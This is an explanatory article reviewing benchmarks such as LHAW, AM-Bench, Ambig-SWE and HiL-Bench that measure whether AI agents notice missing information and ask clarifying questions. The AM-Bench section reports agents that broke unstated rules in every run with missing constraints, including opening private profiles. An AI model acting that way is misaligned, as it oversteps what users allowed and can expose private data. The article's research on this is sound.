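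Hasty models usually realised that something was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. To test whether this was why they stopped asking questions, the researchers took puzzles with three missing facts and rejected any answer given before the third question. Qwen3-30B then collected enough information in 53 percent of runs, up from 28 percent. GPT-5-mini, which already asked plenty of questions, showed no significant change. Qwen could evidently find additional useful questions, although it could also tell from each rejection that it didn't yet know enough, and a real user might not give that feedback.

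### One at a time or all at once

A model allowed four questions can ask them together or wait for each answer before choosing the next. Waiting usually worked better in the logic and gene puzzles, because an answer can make other questions unnecessary. In the animal example, a model that learns the animal has gills needs no more questions, and one that learns it lays no eggs no longer needs to ask about feathers.

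The order of questions can also matter. The medical puzzles follow published diagnostic pathways, where, for example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked questions in the wrong order reached the correct conclusion less often, even when they learned every fact they needed.

Maths was an exception. When Huang and colleagues limited models to one question per turn, several stopped early and guessed. At medium effort, gpt-oss-120B collected enough information in 99.9 percent of the simpler problems with one missing value but only 60 percent of those with four. GPT-5-mini did not have this problem. The likely reason for the exception is that equations show from the start which values are missing, so one answer doesn't help the model choose the next question, and each extra turn is another chance to stop too soon.

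*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from taking turns. In its games, two models with different private information must cooperate, dividing a fixed amount of text among their turns. The models often did no better over several turns than when one summarised its information and the other acted on the summary. A conversation helps only if the participants use each reply to decide what to say next.

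This suggests that an agent preparing a sales report should ask about the calendar and the currency in one message, since neither answer affects the other question. If it doesn't know whether the manager wants a regional breakdown, it should find out before asking which regions to include.

### Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) tests question-asking with a cooperative, two-player version of the board game Battleship. The Captain sees an 8-by-8 grid with hidden ships and, on each turn, either fires at a square or asks a question. The Spotter can see the ships but may answer only yes or no. A game allows at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

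First, 42 people played 126 games in pairs. Pairs that asked more questions tended to hit more accurately, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better players were more willing to ask. Language models then played Captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as their Spotter.

Each question received a score for its expected information gain, in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and less if the Spotter can make mistakes. Grand and colleagues assume that the Spotter is wrong 10 percent of the time, so the score becomes

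*H*(0.1 + 0.8*p*) − *H*(0.1)

where *p* is the probability that the true answer is yes and *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. A question with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.531 bits, the maximum. One with *p* = 0.1 scores 0.21, and one whose answer the Captain could already work out scores nothing. People's questions averaged 0.351 bits. Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, spent 18.5 percent of its questions on things it could already have worked out.

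To improve on this, the researchers gave the models a method for choosing questions:

1. A program generates many complete boards that fit what the Captain has seen, and weights each by how well it fits the Spotter's earlier answers.
2. The language model proposes up to ten questions.
3. Each question becomes a short piece of code that returns yes or no for any board.
4. The software runs this code on all the boards. The weighted share that return yes is *p*, which gives the question's score.
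5. The Captain asks the question with the highest score. After the answer, the software raises the weight of the boards that agree with it and lowers the weight of the rest.

Suppose the program has generated 1,000 equally likely boards. There is a ship in the top row on 480 of them and a ship in the top left corner on 100. Asking about the row scores 0.53 bits and asking about the corner scores 0.21, so the Captain asks about the row. If the Spotter says yes, the 480 boards go from 48 to 89 percent of the total weight, not to 100 percent, because the Spotter may have made a mistake.

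The full method also uses these boards to choose shots and to decide when to ask. It fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. Before each shot, it estimates how likely a hit would be if it asked its best question first, reduces that estimate by 5 percent, and asks only if the reduced estimate is still higher than its current chance of a hit. This is a value-of-information calculation that looks one step ahead.

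With the full method, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in 67 percent of games, at about 1 percent of GPT-5's running costs. Without it, the small model never beat GPT-5. Its win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 percent. (The Captains did not play each other directly. A win means sinking all the ships on the same board in fewer shots.)

The result shows that a model doesn't need to be the best judge of its own questions. It can propose several and let software choose among them. In the best case, the average question chosen this way scored 94 percent of the maximum, well above the human average. One agent may therefore ask better questions than another because of how software selects from the model's proposals, rather than because the model itself is better.

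However, better questions explain only a small part of Llama's victory. The researchers also scored each Captain's targeting accuracy from 0 to 1. Better questions alone raised the scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03, while the full method raised Llama's from 0.37 to 0.76. The smaller models had been getting useful answers but could not turn them into good shots, and most of the improvement came when software did that for them.

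The win rate also doesn't account for how many questions a Captain asked. Llama-4-Scout with the full method typically used all 15, while GPT-5 without it used about eight. Someone who had to answer the questions might well prefer GPT-5, even if it needed a few more shots.

The method depends on a program that can generate possible boards, which is easy to write for Battleship. Grand and colleagues also made it work for Guess Who?, a game of identifying a hidden character, where Llama-4-Scout's success rate rose from 30 to 72 percent. They acknowledge that more general settings may require a learned model of the world. Nobody can write a program, for example, that generates everything a manager might mean by "the usual report". Even in Battleship, expert human players are still hard for any of the models to beat, according to Valerio Pepe, one of the study's lead authors, in MIT EECS's *Teaching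 AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026).

### Regret

A measure of whether a question was worth asking has to count the drawbacks of asking it. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this in scoring what it calls a clarification policy, which is how a model decides whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. A model earns 1 point if it identifies what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. It loses a little for every token it produces, and more for questions that are irrelevant or redundant.

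Ta and colleagues compare each model with a reference planner, a program that attempts the same tasks but works directly with the list of possible meanings and the questions that distinguish them. A model's regret is the planner's average score minus the model's. Because asking helps more in some tasks than in others, they also divide each task's regret by the planner's gain over the best immediate answer. If the planner scores 0.9, the best immediate answer 0.4 and the model 0.65, the regret is 0.25 and the normalised regret is 0.5. A normalised regret of 0 means the model matches the planner, 1 means it does no better than the best immediate answer, and anything above 1 means it does worse.

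The main test used ambiguous factual questions and a cooperative simulated user, and allowed up to five clarifying questions. These are some of the results, from lowest to highest normalised regret:

| Model | Reasoning mode | Identified the meaning | Questions asked | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 75% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
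| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 73% | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes | 80% | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No | 80% | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Yes | 71% | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 77% | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | No | 64% | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| K2-Think V2 | Yes | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, did not consistently rank higher. GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro and had slightly lower regret before normalisation. The fairest comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning reduced regret substantially for Qwen and slightly for Grok, but increased it slightly for DeepSeek.

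K2-Think V2 came last by a wide margin, although it identified the user's meaning about as often as DeepSeek. It asked about four questions per task and produced so much text that it lost 4.6 points on average, when a correct result earns only 1. Its regret mostly reflects the penalty for text, but a user might mind answering four questions more. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had room to improve, since its normalised regret of 0.56 means that it achieved less than half of what good questions could have added.

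### Where puzzles are easier than real tasks

These tests make it much easier to notice that information is missing. The standard prompts for MT-InfoSeek's logic puzzles tell the model that its facts are insufficient and that it must ask questions. When Huang and colleagues removed this reminder, the share of runs in which Qwen3-4B collected enough information fell by 14 percentage points. The share for GPT-5-mini barely changed, so stronger models may depend less on the reminder.

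MT-InfoSeek also doesn't penalize questions, including the surplus ones GPT-5 asked. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real questions differ in effort, delay and risk, but in their medical puzzles, asking where it hurts counts the same as asking a question that would take an invasive test to answer.

The replies in these puzzles and games are more reliable than a user's would be. In MT-InfoSeek's logic puzzles, the reply is usually the least helpful one available, but it is always true. When Ta and colleagues tested models with users who contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash's normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 1.00, which means that its questions were no longer worth asking. Llama 4 Maverick's rose less, from 0.74 to 0.85. Even with cooperative users, when the task was to find a product they would like, none of the three models tested did appreciably better than an immediate answer,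 and Grok 4.1 Fast did much worse, with a normalised regret of 2.0.

Finally, a model has very little left to do once it has its answers. In a logic puzzle, it only has to draw a conclusion, which most models do almost perfectly when they have all the facts. Reliability in the earlier formula is therefore close to 1, whereas an agent that has to write a whole report can still fail after asking a perfect question.

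## Agent tasks with information removed

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released LHAW in February 2026. Pu and colleagues built its 285 incomplete tasks by removing details from longer agent tasks in three existing tests. In MCP-Atlas, agents have to choose and call the right tools on real servers. In TheAgentCompany, they do office work in a simulated software firm, and in SWE-Bench Pro, they fix bugs and other problems in real code.

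### How LHAW removes a fact

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits a task's instructions into separate facts. It rates each one from 0 to 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could work it out (guessability). The best candidates for removal have a high value of

*criticality × (1 − guessability)*

If a wrong value would ruin the task, the name of an output file scores 1, because the agent can't know it without being told. The name of an input file scores 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing the folder's contents. The model then rewrites the instructions without one or two of these facts.

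The ratings are only estimates, so agents attempt each rewritten variant three times without a user. Pu and colleagues call a variant outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if at least one succeeds but the attempts end differently, and benign if all three reach the same successful result. They discard variants in which removing information creates a different task. For example, removing the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which an agent can do perfectly and still fail the original test.

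The trials are needed because a fact can look essential when it isn't. One office task asks for a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", based on attendance records and pay rates. The incomplete version leaves out the instruction to calculate each employee's earnings, but an agent can infer it from the "Total Earnings" heading.

The final mix differs between the three sources, which matters for the results:

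| Source | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 34 | 35 | 100 |

In the runs with questions, the agent had a tool called ask_user, and GPT-4.1 played the user, answering from the original instructions. The agent's prompt also included a warning that the task might be missing critical information and an instruction to ask for it. The results therefore don't show how much agents would gain from asking questions without being prompted to.

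### What the questions brought

Pu and colleagues gave five of the best models at the end of 2025 three attempts at each task. These are the results on MCP-Atlas, scored by pass@3. Each question total is the number of runs in which a model asked questions, multiplied by its average number of questions in those runs.

| Model | Full-information ceiling | No-question baseline | With questions | Gain (points) | Questions | Gain per question |
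|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 31 | 207 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 26 | 162 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 32 | 484 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 32 | 186 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 21 | 139 | 0.15 |

Removing one or two facts from the instructions roughly halved every model's successes, and asking questions recovered between 43 and 67 percent of the loss. The remaining shortfall is probably a little smaller than it looks. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once in three attempts, so those models have ceilings of exactly 100 percent. But a model that solved a task by luck might fail it on another attempt, even with complete instructions.

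Nearly all the gain came from the outcome-critical variants. On those, GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 76 percent, which accounts for 31 of its 32 points. On the benign variants it fell from 95 to 85 percent, or two tasks out of 20. The average gain therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of variants, since a set with fewer outcome-critical ones would have shown a smaller gain from the same questions. The number of missing facts also mattered for most models. Opus 4.5 gained 13 points when one fact was missing and 42 when two were.

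The average gain was 28 points on MCP-Atlas but only about 6 on each of the other two sets. TheAgentCompany's tasks are hard even with complete instructions, so agents often fail them even after getting an answer, which means that reliability in the earlier formula was low. On its outcome-critical variants, Opus 4.5 succeeded 7 percent of the time without questions and 20 percent with them, and no more than 54 percent of the time on the complete versions. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents could infer much of the missing information from the code, and they averaged about 72 percent without asking anything.

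On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than the other models, and its score rose from 69 to 91 percent. None of the others gained more than 4 points.

### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues divide the gain in percentage points by the total number of questions to get the gain per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. The evaluation uses 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, so one point is one task, and a user answered about six questions for each extra task solved. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but from about 484 questions, which is 0.07 points per question, or about 15 questions for each extra task.

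These numbers are much smaller than the gains of up to 73 points per question in the logic puzzles, partly because they are calculated differently. The puzzle gains are divided by the average number of questions per run, while these are divided by the total over all runs. Sonnet 4.5 asked 1.86 questions per task over three attempts, so it gained 17 points per question on the puzzles' scale. That is probably still too low for a user who runs each task once. If an agent asks one question in each of three attempts and succeeds every time, the measure counts three questions but only one solved task.

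Even 15 questions per extra task completed may be worth answering. If each answer takes a minute and a failed task wastes an hour, GPT-5.2's 15 questions save a net 45 minutes per extra task, and Sonnet 4.5's 6 questions save 54. Both models' questions are then well worth answering, although the number of questions per extra task makes GPT-5.2 look less than half as good as Sonnet 4.5.

The measure also favours agents that ask selectively. Suppose ten tasks each lack one fact. One agent asks only about the two most obvious gaps and solves both tasks, so it gains one task per question. Another asks about all ten and solves six, including the same two, so it gains 0.6 tasks per question. The second agent is more useful unless questions are very burdensome, but it ranks lower because its average includes the harder tasks. An agent that doesn't ask when it should loses tasks, but the measure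 divides only by the questions it asked.

On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.24 points per question, the highest figure in the study, compared with 0.04 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 gained more in total, 6.5 points against Gemini's 4.8. Gemini's gain amounts to about four tasks, from what must have been around 20 questions.

The totals also appear to count calls to the ask_user tool rather than individual questions, and a single call can contain several. A language model that graded the agents' questions faulted GPT-5.2's wording in 97 percent of the runs in which it asked any, and the most common fault across the models was putting several questions into one message. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since it interrupts the user less often, but it means that GPT-5.2 probably asked for even more than its total indicates.

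### Telling the agent how busy the user is

An average is a poor guide to the value of the next question, because an agent may ask its most useful questions first. To estimate the value of additional questions, the same agent has to ask different numbers of them on the same tasks. Pu and colleagues came close to this in one experiment, where they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 MCP-Atlas variants three times, each time with a different note added to its instructions. The first note described a supervisor who was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, and told it not to guess. The second described a user who was working on other things but available. The third described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure.

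The results use the checkpoint score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks. Without questions it was 39.3 percent.

| Note about the user | Questions | Gain in checkpoint score | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Available user | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.10 |

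The average gain per question declines only slightly down the table, but the gain from additional questions falls steeply. With no note, the agent asked 62 more questions than with the executive and gained 6.6 more points, or 0.11 per extra question. With the supervisor, it asked 80 more questions than with no note and gained another 2.3 points, or 0.03 per extra question. Using the average would overestimate the value of those 80 questions about threefold.

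These figures also suggest that the agent was too reluctant to disturb the executive. The score is an average over 300 runs, so 6.6 points are equivalent to about 20 completed tasks. Each of the 62 questions that the agent held back would therefore have added roughly a third of a task, while the 80 extra questions to the supervisor added about seven tasks in total.

The agent chose sensibly which questions to drop. It asked 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants for the supervisor and 0.22 on benign variants for the executive. However, the executive's note included an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, which may have affected how the agent worked as well as when it asked. A question's timing can also change its value. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tests this on 84 of the LHAW variants.

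### How much of the gain is noise

Gemini 3 Flash provides an unplanned check on all of these numbers. It asked no questions on SWE-Bench Pro, so its scores should have been the same in both conditions. Its pass@3 score fell by only 1 point, but its checkpoint score rose by 7 points, from 43.5 to 50.5 percent. That rise can't have come from asking questions, though the added warning that something might be missing could have made the model more careful.

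The checkpoint gains of the other models on SWE-Bench Pro were 4.9, 7.5 and 8.1 points, so none is clearly larger than Flash's gain without asking any questions. The small differences in the busy-user experiment need the same caution. The steep drop in the value of additional questions is plausible, but the evidence for it depends partly on a gain of 2.3 points.

Sampling error supports the same conclusion. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, a difference in pass@3 over 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ±13 points. The true margin should be somewhat smaller because both conditions use the same tasks. The MCP-Atlas gains of 21 to 32 points are well above this margin, but the differences between the models' gains are not. The gains of 4 to 7 points on TheAgentCompany could easily be due to chance, especially because its 85 variants come from only 13 original tasks.

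GPT-5.2's gain of 22 points on SWE-Bench Pro is large enough to be real, but luck may have inflated it. Without questions, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants and all of the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues used those same runs to sort the variants. Some variants would then count as outcome-critical only because GPT-5.2 had been unlucky three times, and it would solve a few of them on a second try even without asking. A model with a 30 percent chance of success per attempt fails three times in a row about a third of the time. However, luck seems to have played a limited part, because it should also have made GPT-5.2 fail some of the divergent variants on the second try, and GPT-5.2 solved all of those again.

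Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent of the same outcome-critical variants without asking, so one agent can sometimes infer a fact that another needs to be told. Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of any model on SWE-Bench Pro without questions, 79 percent, and gained nothing when it could ask. Questions could have helped it a great deal on the outcome-critical variants, because it had solved 96 percent of the underlying tasks when the instructions were complete. But it rarely asked any, and GPT-5.2 overtook it by 12 points.

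### Bug reports reduced to a summary

In LHAW, an agent that gains nothing may have failed to notice the gap, asked badly or misused the answer. Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al., ICLR 2026) separately measures how well agents detect that information is missing, ask for it, and use it to solve the task. Its tasks are 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python software that human reviewers judged to be clearly described. GPT-4o reduced each one to a summary that describes the general problem but omits the details a programmer would need to fix it.

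Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions in order to measure how much asking could help. They wrote in the prompt that the user had hidden details and that the agent should request them, with at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder failed to follow this instruction so often that the researchers gave it a separate first stage in which it could only ask questions.

All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, but significantly fewer than when they had the full report. With questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6 percent of the problems and Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8 percent. The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 74 percent. If no model improved by more than that, Sonnet 3.5 must have solved at least 23 percent without asking, so it gained at most 17 percentage points. By the same reasoning, Llama 3.1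 70B, which solved about 5 percent with questions, gained at most about 2 points.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are harder to interpret. The paper's text seems to put its success rate with questions at 41.8 percent, but a breakdown elsewhere works out at about 62 percent, so its score of 89 percent of full-information performance is less reliable. The researchers also ran it without questions on only 100 of the 500 problems, because its long searches made those runs expensive.

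The detection experiment shows how much of this gain would remain if agents could choose whether to ask. Each agent received one of three prompts and either the full report or the summary, without knowing which. The neutral prompt said to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that success depended on having all the relevant details. This table shows how often the agents asked in their first three turns.

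| Model | Neutral prompt: summary | Neutral prompt: full report | Strong prompt: summary | Strong prompt: full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Sonnet models could ask often about the summaries without asking about most of the full reports. Llama asked about both equally often, so its questions were no evidence of whether it had noticed a gap. Qwen 3 Coder benefited when the researchers forced it to ask questions, but it never asked when it had the choice, so it would have gained nothing. If the summaries that Sonnet 4 asked about were typical, it would keep about 82 percent of its gain from asking with the strong prompt and 56 percent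 with the neutral one.

The researchers measured how much each agent learned by converting what it knew before and after its questions into numerical representations of meaning and calculating the distance between them. By this measure, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount (0.136 and 0.135), yet Sonnet solved far more problems. The difference must come from how they used the answers, or from information that the measure doesn't capture. The measure treats all new information alike, so a useless detail can count as much as the line of code that causes the bug.

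Some questions were about things the agent could have found itself. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13 percent of the problems when the user told it which files to change, and 5 percent otherwise. Sonnet 4 solved 67 and 61 percent, respectively. The models chose when to ask about the files, so the two groups of problems may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that a model that searches code well needs less direction.

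The summaries are also vaguer than most real bug reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that reviewers had judged unclear, and found that the real ones more often contained code, error messages and steps to reproduce the problem. Even a poor report from a user therefore usually gives the agent more information than these summaries do, so the agent's questions should add less.

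Their follow-up, *Asking What Matters*, controls the omissions more carefully by removing chosen types of information. On 700 incomplete reports, one coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Questions that restored all the missing information could therefore have raised its success rate by about 20 points on average. Missing error messages and similar details were most strongly associated with failure, ahead of missing descriptions of the expected behaviour, though the estimates overlap too much for a firm ranking. An error message often points to the faulty part of the code, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.

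### Estimating the gain without answering

A simulated user's behavior, such as how much it reveals in each reply, affects the results of a test. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) avoids this by never answering the agent's questions. It records whether the agent asked for information, then estimates what would have happened if the agent had known everything from the start.

The test has 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and writing a report from access logs. Each has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In the complete version of one task, the agent is told to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it is asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, it is told only where the file is. Five models attempted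 every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

An agent succeeds only if it finishes the intended task and obeys all of the intended constraints, including any that the instructions left out. For each run, let *J* be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a clarifying question and 0 if it didn't. *F* is the average success of the same model and harness in three runs on the complete version of the task. The estimated result of the run is

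*(1 − C) × J + C × F*

and the estimated gain is the average of *C × (F − J)* over all runs.

Suppose an agent succeeds in two of its three runs on the complete version of a task. If it asks a question on the incomplete version and fails, its result changes from 0 to 0.67. If it asks and succeeds anyway, its result falls from 1 to 0.67, which corrects for lucky guesses. If it doesn't ask, its result stays the same.

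| What was wrong with the instructions | Success without answers | Runs with a question | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs. The estimated gain was by far the largest for missing goals, at 24.1 points, and only about 3 points for either kind of problem with constraints, mainly because the agents asked less often about constraints. Dividing each gain by the share of runs with a question gives about 76 points per asking run for missing goals and 65 for missing constraints. A question was therefore almost as valuable when constraints were missing, but the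 agents asked one in only 5 percent of those runs.

Agents have a reason to ask about a missing goal because they can't proceed without one, but they can proceed when a constraint is missing. They finished 77.5 percent of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke at least one unstated rule every time. In one scheduling task, a human assistant might not have asked either. The complete instructions forbid opening certain private profiles, but the version with missing constraints drops this rule and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful".

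In LHAW, Opus 4.5 gained 41 points on the MCP-Atlas variants that lacked a constraint. This seems to contradict the AM-Bench result, but the two studies use "constraint" differently. In LHAW, a constraint is typically a detail that determines the right answer, such as whether "top customers" means those with the most revenue or the most orders. In AM-Bench, it is typically a limit on what the agent may open or change. An agent is more likely to wonder what "top" means than to wonder about a prohibition that nobody has mentioned.

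Both studies found that vague instructions can mislead agents more than missing ones do. Agents in AM-Bench asked about missing goals more than twice as often as about ambiguous ones. When Pu and colleagues compared ways of removing facts from the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6 percent of variants with the facts deleted and 19.2 percent of those with the facts replaced by vague phrases such as "the file". They suggest that agents tend to make confident assumptions about vague phrases, while deletions are easier to notice. LHAW's published variants all use deletion, so their gaps may be easier to notice than those in ordinary requests.

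### Harnesses compared with models

Huang and colleagues ran every model in every harness, so they could compare how much the model and the harness each affected question-asking. These figures are averages over the six incomplete versions.

| | Runs with a question | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harness** | | | |
| NullClaw | 26.6% | 19.9% | 36.0% |
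| Codex | 10.7% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| NanoBot | 9.5% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenClaw | 8.5% | 20.7% | 25.8% |
| **Model** | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.2% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.9% | 24.8% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 15.0% | 23.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.2% | 17.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.8% | 13.6% | 18.4% |

Both the estimated gains and the agents' rate of asking questions varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. The standard deviations were 4.3 and 2.2 points for the gains, and 7.4 and 3.9 points for the rate of asking. Codex had the highest success rate without answers, but NullClaw's estimated success rate with answers was higher than Codex's because its agents asked more than twice as often.

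Almost all of the difference came from NullClaw, so this result doesn't establish that harnesses generally matter more than models. When Huang and colleagues left NullClaw out, the standard deviation of the asking rate fell to 0.9 points between harnesses and 2.7 between models, which reverses the order. With only four harnesses, one unusual harness can decide the comparison. The study also didn't identify what in NullClaw makes agents ask. NullClaw's agents asked about 6 points more often than the others even when the instructions were complete, so some of its lead reflects a general readiness to ask rather than an ability to notice missing information.

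The pairing of model and harness had an even larger effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 percent of its runs in NullClaw, with an estimated gain of 27 points, but in only 3 percent of its runs in OpenClaw, with an estimated gain of 0.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4 percent of runs) than in NullClaw (10.5 percent). Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in only one of these harnesses would have suggested either that it asks in nearly half of its runs or that it almost never asks.

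### Why AM-Bench's estimate is optimistic

The formula assumes that a single question gets the agent everything the instructions left out, so an agent that asks only where to save a file receives the same credit as one that asks about every gap. It also assumes that the user answers fully and correctly, and that the agent then works as well as if it had started with complete instructions. In LHAW, where agents received real replies to their questions, they mostly performed worse than they did with complete instructions.

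The estimate also leaves out anything that happened before the question. If an agent opens a forbidden file and then asks for permission, the formula replaces the whole run with clean runs on the complete task, even though no answer could undo the violation. The token counts likewise omit the agent's work before the question.

The estimate also does not account for mistakes the agent makes after the user answers. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user reveals the requirements of a coding task gradually, and agents still introduce bugs and forget requirements they were given.

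The estimate could still be too low for products that encourage questions. Huang and colleagues did not promise the agents a reply or give them a tool for asking, and they ran Codex in a mode without user interaction. AM-Bench's agents asked in 14 percent of their runs on incomplete tasks. LHAW's agents had a tool for asking and a warning that something might be missing. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which asked least on MCP-Atlas, asked in 44 percent of its runs there.

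## Coding and database tasks whose gaps appear during the work

An agent in LHAW or AM-Bench can often tell from the instructions alone that something is missing. In real projects, many gaps appear only after the work has started. For example, a client might ask how many "quick pit stops" a racing team made. An agent may reasonably expect the database's documentation to define "quick", and has to look there to find out that it doesn't. Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published HiL-Bench in April 2026 to test whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them.

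### How the tasks work

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half are coding problems from SWE-Bench Pro, and half come from BIRD, a test in which an agent answers plain-language questions by writing SQL database queries. Human annotators altered each task to include three to five blockers, 1,131 in total.

About 42 percent of the blockers are missing information, such as the length of a quick pit stop. Another 36 percent are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", because people disagree about which countries those are. The remaining 22 percent are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

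A blocker must meet seven criteria. It must be realistic, arise naturally from the task, and prevent a correct result until it is resolved. It must also have one exact answer, which the agent cannot find in its files, guess, or infer from the answer to another blocker. Trinh and colleagues reject common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer would guess them.

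They also discard any task that their reference models solve more than 5 percent of the time without asking, so the gain from asking is almost the same as the score with questions. The filter applies to whole tasks, though, so an agent may still be able to resolve a single blocker by guessing. A contradiction may leave only two options, and an agent that guesses at four such contradictions will get all four right 6 percent of the time.

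The agent is prompted to ask questions through a tool called ask_human when it can't resolve something from its surroundings. Llama 3.3 70B simulates the user and gives only stored answers. It rejects questions that are too broad, and if a question covers several blockers, it gives the answer to only one, so an agent that bundles its questions into one message would do badly.

The tool also rejects some valid questions. In a check against human judgments, it recognised 91 percent of them. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four blockers will get all four answers only 69 percent of the time, unless it rephrases the rejected questions.

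Trinh and colleagues tested whether the gaps emerge during the work by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the ask_human tool, but no access to the databases or their documentation. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the question itself. The test covered only one model and only the database tasks. An agent with nothing to investigate might also ask less for other reasons, but those reasons are unlikely to account for a drop of 50 points.

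The person who writes the instructions may be able to fill some of these gaps before the agent starts. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) reused 100 of the coding tasks to test software that questions people as they write instructions. The share of blockers that simulated writers addressed was 4.5 to 13 percentage points higher than when the software questioned them only about the finished text. The software mostly reminded them of things they had left out.

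### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions separately from its results. Precision is the share of its questions that hit a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

*2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of the blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is only 8 percent. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so the agent scores 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5 percent, while an ordinary average would give it 44 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything.

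If every useful question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to twice the number of blockers resolved, divided by the total number of questions and blockers. For the agent above, this gives 8 ÷ 55.

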